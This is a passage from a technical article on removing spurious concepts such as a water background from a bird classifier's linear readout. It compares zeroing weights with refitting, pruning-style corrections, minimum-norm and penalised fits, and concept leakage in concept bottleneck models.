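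Sometimes zeroing does much worse, because a kept concept's weight had the wrong sign for use without water. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which two variables have a positive relation overall and a negative one once a third is held fixed. With two concepts, the formula in *Linear Model and Extensions* implies that the weight of concept $j$ in the original fit has the sign of

$$\rho_{jt} - \rho_{kt}\,\rho_{jk},$$

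where $\rho_{jt}$ and $\rho_{kt}$ are the correlations of the kept and removed concepts with the target, and $\rho_{jk}$ is their correlation with each other. Let the kept concept be "swimming", with a correlation of 0.5 with the target and 0.7 with water, while water has a correlation of 0.8 with the target. Then 0.5 − 0.56 is negative. If all three have variance 1, the original weights are −0.118 for swimming and 0.882 for water.

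Zeroing the weight on water leaves a classifier that counts swimming as evidence against a waterbird. Its squared error is 1.13, worse than always predicting the average. Refitting without water gives swimming a weight of 0.5 and lowers the squared error to 0.75. The designer may not want that weight either, since birds swim only where there is water. But checking the signs of the weights left after zeroing is easy and would catch this failure.

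### A correction without labels

The target does not appear in the regression that produces $\boldsymbol\delta$. Under squared loss, someone who has the old weights and a pile of unlabelled photographs can therefore compute the refitted weights from the covariances of the activations:

$$\boldsymbol\delta = \Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol\sigma.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the kept concepts and $\boldsymbol\sigma$ is the vector of their covariances with the removed concept. If training penalised the squared weights with strength $\tau$, the same formula holds with $\Sigma+\tau I$ in place of $\Sigma$.

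Refitting does not need labels because $e$ is uncorrelated with the kept concepts, so fitting those concepts to the old readout's scores gives the same weights as fitting them to the labels. The refitted readout is therefore the closest approximation to the original that the kept concepts allow on those data. On biased data, it approximates a readout that relied on water.

The photographs must come from the same conditions as the original training data. In the beak example, beak and water have a covariance of 0.8 only because both follow the target. On balanced photographs the covariance would be zero, so the correction would be zero too, leaving the designer with the zeroed readout and its error of 0.611. If the balanced photographs were labelled, the designer could do better by fitting the beak directly to the target, which gives 0.5 again.

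### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Researchers who wanted smaller networks arrived at the same correction. Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, a method that deletes one weight from a trained network and adjusts all the others to compensate. At a minimum of the training error $E$ the slope is zero, so a small change $\delta\mathbf w$ in the weights raises the error by about $\tfrac12\,\delta\mathbf w^{\top}H\,\delta\mathbf w$. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the error and describes how it curves. Minimising this rise, on the condition that weight $q$ ends at zero, gives

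$$\delta\mathbf w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}\mathbf e_q, \qquad L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}},$$

where $\mathbf e_q$ is the vector with a one in place $q$ and zeros elsewhere, and $L_q$ is the resulting rise in error.

For a linear readout whose loss is half the average squared error, $H$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $1/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is the variance of the remainder $r$. The kept weights then change by $w_k\boldsymbol\delta$, and the loss rises by half of $\Delta_{\text{refit}}$ because of the factor of one half in its definition. Both results are exact because the squared error is quadratic in the weights. In a deeper network, the method neglects higher-order terms, so its results are approximate.

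An earlier method, Optimal Brain Damage, treats $H$ as diagonal. For a readout, this assumes that the concepts are uncorrelated, in which case the best edit is to zero the weight and leave the others unchanged. Hassibi and Stork found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they tried. On three small benchmark problems, their method matched the accuracy of networks with 58, 39 and 39 weights using 14, 15 and 4 weights respectively, without retraining.

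Later work applies the method one layer at a time. *OBS-Diff* (2025), which prunes image generators, computes the Hessian from a layer's inputs alone, as $2XX^{\top}$, so it needs no labels either. It also updates the inverse Hessian after each deletion. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes the compensation step as moving the deleted weight's contribution onto the remaining correlated inputs, but skips the inverse Hessian update to save computation. When several correlated concepts are removed together, skipping this update gives weights that differ from those of a true refit.

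Pruning, however, is meant to preserve a network's behaviour, so it targets the weights whose removal changes that behaviour least. The designer of the bird classifier chooses a weight, often a large one, because of the concept it represents, and wants the predictions for ducks in woods to change. A correction that keeps the scores on the training pictures as close as possible to the old ones helps with calibration but can also preserve the fault the designer wants to fix.

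### What changes under logistic loss

The formula above does not carry over directly to logistic regression, where zeroing and refitting sometimes agree even though the concepts are correlated. In the earlier example, where water agrees with the label 95% of the time and shape 90%, shape had a weight of 2.20, and refitting on shape alone gives 2.20 again. Least squares on the same data would raise the weight on shape from 0.32 to 0.80. Squared loss fits the score to a fixed target, so the weight on shape depends on how much of that target water already accounts for. In logistic regression, the log-odds from independent pieces of evidence add up, so removing water leaves the weight on shape unchanged.

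If the activations follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix in both classes, the best logistic weights satisfy $\mathbf w^{\text{refit}} = \mathbf w + w_k\boldsymbol\delta$ exactly, where $\boldsymbol\delta$ comes from regressing water on the kept concepts *within* each class. The designer therefore needs class labels to compute the correction. If water is uncorrelated with the kept concepts within each class, zeroing its weight gives the same classifier as refitting, except possibly for the intercept.

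Refitting a logistic classifier without a concept can change the remaining weights even if that concept is uncorrelated with all the others. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) calls this non-collapsibility, meaning that what a weight measures depends on which other variables are in the model. *Causal Covariate Selection for the Imputation-based Regression Calibration Method* (2023) notes that leaving out variables uncorrelated with the rest pulls the remaining logistic weights towards zero.

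Suppose that shape and water are independent of each other and each equally often +1 and −1, and that the log-odds of a waterbird are 1 × shape + 2 × water. Among pictures with a shape activation of +1, half have log-odds of 3 and half have −1, which are probabilities of 95% and 27%. These average 61%, so refitting without water lowers the weight of shape from 1 to $\ln(0.61/0.39)$, or 0.45. Zeroing the water weight leaves the shape weight at 1, and the classifier then gives these pictures a 73% probability of showing a waterbird, though only 61% do. Zeroing therefore makes the classifier overconfident here, whereas it left the scores too small in the least-squares example with the beak.

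There is no exact formula of this kind for the general case. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) points out that earlier approximations used Taylor series and so hold only for small weights. A spurious concept worth removing may well have a large weight, in which case these approximations would not hold.

### One Newton step instead of retraining

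A cheaper alternative to refitting with logistic loss is to take one step of Newton's method from the zeroed weights. The method replaces the loss by the quadratic curve that matches its slope and curvature at the current weights, and moves to the bottom of that curve:

$$\mathbf w^{(1)} = \mathbf w - H^{-1}\mathbf g.$$

Here $\mathbf g$ is the gradient of the loss and $H$ is its Hessian, both computed on the kept concepts at their old weights. Under squared loss, one Newton step gives exactly the refitted weights. In the example with shape and water, the gradient at a weight of 1 is 0.120 and the Hessian is 0.197, so one step moves the weight to 0.39. A second step moves it to the refitted value of 0.45.

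According to *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025), statisticians first used the one-step update to measure how much a single observation affects a fit. Researchers in machine unlearning now use it to delete training examples from a model without retraining, and *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes a version that adds random noise after the step. Influence functions, which estimate how the best weights respond to a small change in the loss, lead to the same kind of formula.

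Hu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply the idea to removing concepts from a model like that of Koh and colleagues. Removing a concept changes the number of weights in both the concept predictor and the readout, but the update requires the old and new models to have the same shape. Hu, Ren and colleagues therefore keep the removed concept in place and fix its activation at zero, which for a linear readout is equivalent to removing it. They take a step for the concept predictor, then one for the readout using the updated activations.

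The concept predictor's full Hessian is too large to invert, so Hu and colleagues approximate it layer by layer. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the same edit and adds a fourth dataset. The table compares the F1 scores of the edited models with those of models retrained from scratch without the removed concepts. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model identifies. Editing times come from Hu and colleagues, except for the skin images.

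| Dataset | F1, retrained | F1, edited (Hu and colleagues) | F1, edited (Lin and colleagues) | Minutes, retrained | Minutes, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays, 10 concepts | 0.845 | 0.840 | 0.841 | 258.8 | 2.4 |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 0.781 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 87.2 | 0.6 |
| CelebA, 32 concepts | 0.378 | 0.376 | 0.377 | 355.9 | 2.5 |
| Skin images, 7 concepts | 0.770 | – | 0.761 | 36.1 | 0.3 |

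The edits are more than a hundred times faster and lose less than one point of F1. On the X-rays, the birds and CelebA, the difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The layer-by-layer approximation also improves accuracy. The version without it scored only 0.821 on the X-rays and 0.758 on the birds, perhaps because inverting the full Hessian is numerically unstable.

These figures are weaker evidence about spurious concepts than they seem, because the experimenters removed concepts at random, one from the X-ray model and ten from the bird model, and a random concept may matter little. In a harder test on the bird model, they removed up to ten of the most influential concepts. F1 fell by more than 0.025, and the edited model stayed within 0.005 of the retrained one, so the edit reproduced most of the effect of retraining. But the main comparisons leave out plain zeroing,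 so they cannot show how much adjusting the other weights contributed. They also measure F1 on ordinary test data, which doesn't show how well the edited model would classify a duck in a wood.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the errors accumulate over repeated edits. They corrupted 10% of the concept labels for part of the bird data, then removed the damage in ten rounds, each starting from the model edited in the previous round. The edited model performed slightly worse than the retrained one, but the gap did not grow.

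The edit saves time mostly on the concept predictor, so it is mainly a substitute for retraining the whole model. For the readout alone, Hu and colleagues themselves recommend ordinary retraining, because a single linear layer takes little compute to train and retraining is more accurate than the approximation.

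## When there are more features than training examples

The refitting formulas for squared loss assume that the training data determine a single best readout. That assumption fails when the readout has more features than training examples, as when a sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of features and the designer has a few hundred labelled pictures. Many readouts then fit every training label exactly. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) notes that the weights can then change without affecting the readout's output on any training example, so the data don't determine them uniquely.

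If the weights start at zero, gradient descent on squared loss still ends at one particular readout, the *minimum-norm solution*, which is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This is because each step only adds multiples of the training examples' activations, so the weights never gain a component at right angles to all of them. Removing a concept changes which exact fit is smallest, so it can change the predictions even when the concept contains no extra information about the label.

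Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, gave the first full analysis of this effect. They assume that the kept concepts determine both the label and the spurious concept without noise. This rules out two common explanations for why removal lowers accuracy, both described in an article by the Stanford AI Lab. One is that the kept concepts are too noisy to predict the label well alone, and the other is that the removal damaged them. Any remaining loss comes from having too few training examples.

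### One training example

Suppose two kept concepts have activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, the label is $2a_1+2a_2$, and the spurious activation is $a_1+\alpha a_2$ for some number $\alpha$. The only training example has $a_1=1$ and $a_2=0$, so its spurious activation is 1 and its label is 2.

A readout with a weight of 2 on the first kept concept fits this example, and its squared weights sum to 4. A readout with a weight of 1 on that concept and 1 on the spurious concept also fits, but its squared weights sum to 2, so training produces the second readout. Khani and Liang compare the original and refitted readouts, and the zeroed readout follows from their weights.

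| | Kept weights | Spurious weight | Prediction on the training example | Error on a new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | $(2-\alpha)\,a_2$ |
| Zeroed | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | $a_1+2a_2$ |
| Refitted | 2, 0 | 0 | 2 | $2a_2$ |

The training example contains no information about $a_2$. Refitting without the spurious concept gives $a_2$ a weight of 0, while the original readout in effect gives it a weight of $\alpha$ through the spurious concept. The true weight is 2, so refitting raises the error whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4.

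Zeroing also ignores $a_2$, and it gives $a_1$ the wrong weight. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ average zero and are uncorrelated in new inputs, zeroing's average squared error exceeds refitting's by the variance of $a_1$. Zeroing can still do better when the two activations tend to have opposite signs. For example, the input (2, −1) has a label of 2, and the zeroed readout predicts 2 while the refitted one predicts 4.

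If the designer excludes the spurious concept and continues gradient descent from the zeroed weights, training ends at the refitted weights. This holds for any number of examples, because the zeroed weights also have no component at right angles to the training examples.

### How much weight the spurious concept gets

Let the rows of $A$ hold the kept activations of the training examples, and let $\mathbf s$ and $\mathbf t$ hold their spurious activations and labels. The matrix $K=AA^\top$ then measures how similar the examples are to each other in their kept concepts. The minimum-norm readout gives the spurious concept the weight

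$$w_k=\frac{\mathbf s^\top K^{-1}\mathbf t}{1+\mathbf s^\top K^{-1}\mathbf s}.$$

Refitting still adds $w_k\boldsymbol\delta$ to the kept weights, as in ordinary least squares, but $\boldsymbol\delta$ now holds the minimum-norm weights that reproduce the spurious activation from the kept activations. With more kept concepts than examples, these weights reproduce it exactly on the training data, so refitting does not increase training error. Zeroing leaves an error of $w_k a_k$ on every training example. If new inputs vary equally and independently in every direction, zeroing also has a higher average squared error on them than refitting, by $w_k^2\lVert\boldsymbol\delta\rVert^2$.

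Khani and Liang's main result gives the exact condition under which refitting without the spurious concept is worse than keeping it. Both readouts are correct in the directions that the training examples cover, so their errors differ only in the uncovered directions. In those directions, some multiple $c$ of the concept best predicts the label on the test data, and removal raises the error if $w_k$ lies between 0 and $2c$. Removal therefore does harm if the relation between concept and label in the training examples carries over well enough to the uncovered directions.

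The answer can differ between groups of test inputs. In another of their examples the true weights on three kept concepts are (2, 2, 2), and the spurious activation is $a_1+2a_2-2a_3$. Training on the single input (1, 0, 0) gives an original readout equivalent to (2, 2, −2) and a refitted one of (2, 0, 0). Removal therefore hurts on inputs that vary mostly in the second concept and helps on those that vary mostly in the third. (Khani and Liang's text has these two groups the wrong way round.)

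### Balanced data give no guarantee

Even on balanced data, $w_k$ can be nonzero, because it depends on $\mathbf s^\top K^{-1}\mathbf t$, which can differ from zero when the spurious concept and the label are independent.

Suppose there are four photographs, one for each combination of bird and background, with labels and water activations of ±1. Each photograph also activates one kept concept of its own, with strength 1 when the background matches the bird and strength 2 when it does not. The weight on water is then 1.5/3.5 = 0.43. Fitting a photograph through a weakly activated concept takes a large weight, so using water reduces the weights needed for the two matching photographs by more than it increases those needed for the other two. If all four strengths were equal, the weight on water would be zero.

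Khani and Liang prove that balance in both the training and the test data does not determine whether removal helps. In one of their examples, the true weights are (1, 0, 1, 0) and the spurious activation is $a_1+a_2-a_3-a_4$. The training inputs are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), with labels 1 and 0. The spurious activation is 1 for both inputs, so it cannot distinguish the labels, but it still gets a weight of 1/3.

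The table shows predictions for two pairs of test inputs. The first pair comes from the paper. The second is constructed to have the same labels and spurious activations but give the opposite result.

| | Labels | Original | Zeroed | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 and 0 | −0.33 and −0.33 | −0.67 and −0.67 | 0 and 0 |
| (0, −2, 1, −4) and (−1, −1, 1, −4) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.67 and −0.33 | 0 and −1 |

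Refitting is the best of the three on the first pair and the worst on the second. Nobody could predict this difference from the labels and spurious activations, because they are identical in training and in both tests.

Khani and Liang prove that removing the spurious concept never raises the error if the label and the spurious concept depend on different kept concepts and the test inputs vary equally and independently in all directions. The first condition isn't enough on its own, and real concept activations rarely meet the second.

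### Removing one of two spurious concepts

Refitting without one spurious concept can increase the weight on another. Suppose that the true weights are (2, 2, 2), that the two spurious activations are $a_1-3a_2$ and $a_1-3a_3$, and that the only training input is (1, 0, 0). Both spurious activations are 1, and the label is 2. The original readout puts a weight of 2/3 on the first kept concept and on each spurious one. After refitting without the second spurious concept, the weights on the first kept concept and the first spurious one both rise to 1.

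The readout is now more sensitive to the first spurious concept, and its effective weight on $a_2$ moves from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2. Zeroing the second spurious concept would instead leave the weight on the first at 2/3, but the readout would predict 1.33 for the training example. Refitting increases the sensitivity to the first concept only when the two concepts overlap in the training data and change the score in the same direction.

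Khani and Liang found a small effect of this kind on CelebA, in a network that predicts whether a person is wearing lipstick. They gave it hair colour and earrings as extra inputs, then retrained it without hair colour. Accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.3% on people with earrings but no lipstick, and from 68.5% to 66.7% when an adversary could choose the earrings input. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites a similar finding by Li and colleagues, that reducing a model's use of one shortcut increases its dependence on others.

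### Experiments with few labels

Khani and Liang tested whether removal has uneven effects outside the linear theory, on three tasks with few labelled examples:

- In Double-MNIST, each picture shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the task is to name the left one. The spurious feature is the label of the right digit, which matches the left digit in 90% of pictures. They trained a small network on 1,000 pictures.
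- On CelebA, they trained a similar network on 1,000 photographs to detect lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature.
- For toxic comments, they trained a logistic regression on word frequencies in 500 comments. The spurious features were 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese".

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 runs. "Attacked" means an adversary chooses the value of the spurious feature for each input.

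| | Share of data | Original | Retrained without the feature | Retrained with self-training | Original, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 100 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 47.3 |
| Same digits | 90 | 96.6 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 49.6 |
| Different digits | 10 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 56.7 | 24.4 |
| CelebA, all | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 | 66.7 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
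| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 | 33.3 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 | 79.6 |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 76.4 |
| Toxic comments, all | 100 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 74.9 |

Removal lowered overall accuracy by about one point or less, but accuracy for some groups rose or fell much more. It rose by 26 points for people with earrings only and fell by 11 for people with both lipstick and earrings. Among the toxic comments, the gap between the identity terms with the highest and lowest accuracy narrowed from 70.1 to 28.4 points. But accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" fell by 40 points, while accuracy on harmless ones containing it rose by 19.

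The pictures given to the retrained image networks still showed the right-hand digit or the earrings, because Khani and Liang removed only the separate input that encoded this information. This may be why accuracy on pictures with two different digits stayed well below accuracy on the rest. On Double-MNIST, the gap between the original and retrained networks shrank as the number of labelled pictures grew, as the theory predicts.

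These experiments compare the original model with one retrained without the feature, and none of them tests zeroing. The CelebA attack results can be used to estimate its effect. If the network receives 1 for earrings and 0 for no earrings, zeroing changes nothing for people without earrings, so accuracy on those two groups stays at 85.4% and 79.6%. For people with earrings, zeroing has the same effect as an attack that switches the input to 0. Accuracy on those who also wear lipstick would then fall to about 76%, compared with 84.1% after retraining. Overall accuracy would be between 80.5% and 82.8%, depending on accuracy in the small earrings-only group. Retraining was therefore probably better than zeroing for people with both earrings and lipstick, and about as good or slightly better overall.

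### Self-training on the original model's predictions

Khani and Liang's remedy is to use the original model, which includes the spurious feature, to predict labels for many unlabelled inputs. They then train a new model without that feature on the true and predicted labels together.

In the example with one training input, the original readout would label new inputs as $2a_1+\alpha a_2$, and the new linear readout would learn the weights $(2, \alpha)$. With enough unlabelled inputs, the new readout makes exactly the same predictions as the original but doesn't use the spurious activation.

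In the experiments, self-training recovered all of the lost accuracy on Double-MNIST, 0.7 of the 1.0 points lost on CelebA, and about half of the loss on toxic comments. Khani and Liang attribute the weaker result on comments partly to the data, because some comments are toxic only in combination with certain identity terms and some of the human labels are biased.

Self-training could defeat the purpose for the bird classifier, because the new readout also copies the original's mistakes on ducks in woods. In the experiments, the copy was imperfect. This helped on CelebA, where the earrings-only group kept nearly all of its gain, but on Double-MNIST, accuracy on different digits fell back from 64.1% to 56.7%. Self-training is better suited to cases where the designer trusts the original predictions but cannot rely on having the feature later.

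*In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to noisy labels and to test data from new places. It first trains a network to predict the extra information from the input, then fine-tunes that network on labels predicted by a model that has the extra information. On satellite pictures of cropland in the American Midwest, adding location and vegetation data as inputs raised accuracy in the training states from 94.5% to 95.3% but lowered it in two other states from 90.3% to 84.2%. In-N-Out reached 95.5% and 91.9%. Self-training alone, which is closer to Khani and Liang's version, reached 94.9% and 91.2%.

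### Ridge and lasso penalties

Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights to the summed squared error. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the ridge solution in closed form. This solution approaches the minimum-norm solution as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. The formula for $w_k$ still holds with $K+\lambda I$ in place of $K$.

A stronger penalty makes the results of zeroing and refitting more similar. In the example with one training input, refitting doubles the first kept weight from 1 to 2 when $\lambda$ is 0, but raises it from 0.67 to 1 when $\lambda$ is 1 and only from 0.20 to 0.22 when $\lambda$ is 8. With a very large penalty, each weight becomes proportional to its feature's covariance with the label, whatever other features are present, so removing one feature hardly affects the rest. The scores are then much too small, although their signs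 may still be right.

The penalty also affects how much the original readout relies on the spurious concept. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied noisy labels that depend only on the intended features. With more examples than features and no penalty, linear regression does not rely on the spurious features on average. As the penalty grows from zero, this reliance rises and then falls. Under some conditions on the data, they prove that the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where reliance is still rising. A designer who tunes the penalty on biased data will therefore tend to choose a readout that uses the background.

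They also show that a model with many more random features than examples behaves like ridge regression with a positive penalty, even if nobody adds one. This extends Khani and Liang's explanation to noisy labels and to a simple kind of non-linear model.

A penalty can have the opposite effect on features that barely vary. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted linear readouts to predict people's birth years from 4,096 internal activations of the language model Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the readout put most of its weight on low-variance directions, and changing the model's activity along the readout's direction did not move its answers towards the intended year. With a well-chosen ridge penalty, the same kind of change roughly halved the error. A background such as water usually varies a lot between pictures, so Bombari and Mondelli's result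 probably applies better to it.

Lasso penalises the sum of absolute weights, and zeroing a weight in a lasso fit can change nothing or remove everything the classifier learned. *Data-Driven Equation Discovery for Nonlinear Liquid Film Flows* (2026) notes that ridge gives highly correlated features similar weights instead of selecting among them. Lasso often selects one. In the example with one training input, suppose the spurious activation is 1.1 instead of 1. Minimising the sum of absolute weights then puts all the weight on the spurious concept, and zeroing it leaves a readout that always predicts 0. If the activation is 0.9, all the weight goes to the kept concept, so zeroing changes nothing and gives the same result as refitting.

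Lasso can avoid a spurious concept if the true rule uses only a few features and the labels have no noise. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) proves that fitting such data exactly with the smallest sum of absolute weights can recover the true rule. But it finds that small changes in the penalty can greatly alter accuracy on new data while the training error stays small, so a low training error doesn't show that the penalty is right.

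### Small weights under logistic loss

In classification, the preference for small weights can cause problems even when there are fewer features than examples. If a linear readout can separate the training classes perfectly, gradient descent on logistic loss approaches the *max-margin* solution. This is the readout with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

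In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature always gave the correct label. Another, ten times as large, agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The classifier got every training example right but scored below 40% on test data where the large feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It relied on the large feature for most examples, because that feature needed only a small weight, and used the noise features to memorise the exceptions.

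Zeroing the large feature's weight in such a classifier would leave the memorised noise weights in place. Refitting without that feature would remove the main reason for those weights, which is to outweigh the feature on the exceptions, where it is misleading.

Puli and colleagues saw the same reliance with an explicit penalty on squared weights. They propose losses that discourage large margins instead. These raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the loss. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that controlling the margin is not always enough. In the linear networks it analyses, a shortcut shared by most training examples keeps a large influence on the output as long as examples within each group vary enough.

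## Traces of the removed concept in the features that remain

After either zeroing or refitting, the readout no longer uses the water activation. The designer of the bird classifier probably also wants the prediction to stay the same when the background changes and the bird does not. Neither edit guarantees this, because a kept concept may be a proxy for water, its activation may respond to water as well as to its own concept, or part of the network may bypass the concepts.

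On biased data, even a perfect bird classifier's predictions correlate with water, since most waterbirds are on water, so this correlation does not prove that the stronger goal has failed. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) instead uses a causal test, in which a feature derives from a concept if changing the concept in the input changes the feature. By that test, a "sand" activation derives from the background, but a good "beak" activation does not.

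### One proxy can reverse the comparison

With only a beak score and a water score, refitting gave a lower error on balanced data than zeroing (0.500 against 0.611). Now add a sand score, equal to the water score plus independent noise of variance 1. The original readout gives sand a weight of 0, because the sand score is only a noisier copy of the water score. Without water, the best weights on biased data solve

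$$2w_{\text{beak}} + 0.8\,w_{\text{sand}} = 1, \qquad 0.8\,w_{\text{beak}} + 2w_{\text{sand}} = 0.8,$$

which gives 0.405 for the beak and 0.238 for sand. The last column of the table assumes normal distributions and a threshold at zero.

| | Beak weight | Sand weight | Squared error in training | Squared error on balanced data | Correct on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0 | 0.265 | 0.957 | 62% |
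| Water zeroed | 0.265 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 75% |
| Refitted without water | 0.405 | 0.238 | 0.405 | 0.632 | 71% |
| Refitted without water or sand | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 75% |

On balanced data, zeroing now has a lower error than refitting. One extra unit of water in a picture raises the sand score by one unit, which raises the refitted classifier's score by 0.238, about 40% of the original effect of 0.588. Background concepts have reappeared in this way in a refitted bird classifier. A designer who compares the two edits on biased data would wrongly choose refitting, because it has the lower error there.

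The result depends on how good the proxy is. If the noise in the sand score has a variance above about 1.25, refitting again does better than zeroing. If the variance is only 0.25, refitting's error on balanced data rises to 0.790. Removing both sand and water before refitting gives the best result, but the designer has to know that sand is a proxy.

Zeroing avoids the proxy here only because the original readout did not use it. Suppose instead that the water and sand scores both measure the background, with independent noise of variance 0.25 and 1 respectively. The original readout then gives water a weight of 0.364 and sand a weight of 0.091. Zeroing the water weight leaves the sand weight in place, so the prediction still depends on the background.

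### Leakage in learned activations

A sand score is a proxy even if it measures sand perfectly. Leakage is a fault in the activation itself, which encodes information other than the concept it is named for. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its activation for "young", because the name helps to predict the class "male". Similarly, an activation for "webbed feet" could rise when the picture contains water.

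Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task leakage score compares a concept's activation $\hat c_i$ with its true value $c_i$ as predictors of the label $y$:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

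Here $I$ is mutual information and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. Suppose there are two equally common classes and the true value of the webbed-feet concept matches the label 90% of the time, which gives 0.53 bits of information about the label. If the activation matches the label 95% of the time, it gives 0.71 bits, and the score is 0.18. A second score measures interconcept leakage using the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

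High accuracy on the concepts does not rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on an artificial dataset, and both got more than 99% of the concepts and about 99% of the labels right. They then replaced the activations with the true concepts. One model's readout did as well as a readout trained on true concepts, while the other's was 30 percentage points less accurate. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this accuracy gap and the concepts-task score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Giving the concept labels more weight in training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

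Both scores subtract any relation between the true concepts, so neither counts a proxy such as sand, which predicts water because the two actually occur together. A designer who has removed water should therefore check each remaining concept's interconcept score with water, which measures leakage, and its true correlation with water.

Models that pass only a yes or no for each concept to the readout leak much less than models that pass a continuous activation. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found almost no concepts-task leakage in the yes-or-no models on three image datasets. One of these, PartImageNet, has 158 classes but labels for only 40 concepts, so a readout trained on the true concepts classifies only about 12% of pictures correctly. The yes-or-no models reached 9 to 10%, while the continuous models reached 71 to 75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network.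 Most of the continuous models' accuracy must therefore come from information that the concept labels do not contain. On bird pictures with 112 concepts, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate.

These scores do not identify what leaks. Alshami and colleagues also traced the bird models' activations back to regions of the picture. One common method placed only 26 to 40% of the evidence for a concept in the region that shows it, and another placed 53 to 68% there. The rest could come from other parts of the bird or from the background. They then tested the models on synthetic pictures in which one attribute of a bird, such as its wing colour, had been replaced with another. The models recognised the new attribute in only 28 to 34% of cases, which is below chance, probably because they had memorised which attributes go together in each species.

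Park's test does not require estimating mutual information. He shuffles the concept labels across the training images, so that they no longer match, and trains the model on the shuffled labels. A classifier that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. The label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues did much better than chance, because its readout could still predict the class from the continuous activations.

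Other measures compare how well learned and true concepts predict the label when the readout can use only some of them. Still others estimate the leaked information with a separately trained classifier. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) got more stable estimates from some kinds of classifier than from others, but they tested their measure mainly on synthetic data.

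### Branches that bypass the concepts

The second layer of a hybrid classifier can let information about water affect the classifier's score without using any named concept, and leakage scores may not detect this. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a concepts-task score of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for a model called ECBM. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

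Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) defends such branches in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, arguing that concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. On this view, leakage is benign if the model remains accurate and correcting its concepts still improves its predictions. The paper accepts that leakage may help a model exploit spurious correlations but sets this aside as a general problem of neural networks, so its defence does not help a designer who wants to remove the water concept.

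One of the proposed conditions for benign leakage would even work against that designer. It requires the branch to encode all the information about the label that is in the picture but not in the concepts. Water predicts the label in biased data, so once it is off the concept list, a retrained branch that meets the condition has to encode it.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the proposed conditions do not guarantee safe corrections either. They construct cases that meet the conditions as closely as one likes, yet correcting a concept while the branch stays fixed increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount. The readout has learned to combine the branch with the concept's usual mistakes, and correcting only the concept disrupts that combination. Zeroing a weight also leaves the branch fixed,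 so it could cause similar harm, although the theorem does not cover it.

### Erasing a direction with LEACE

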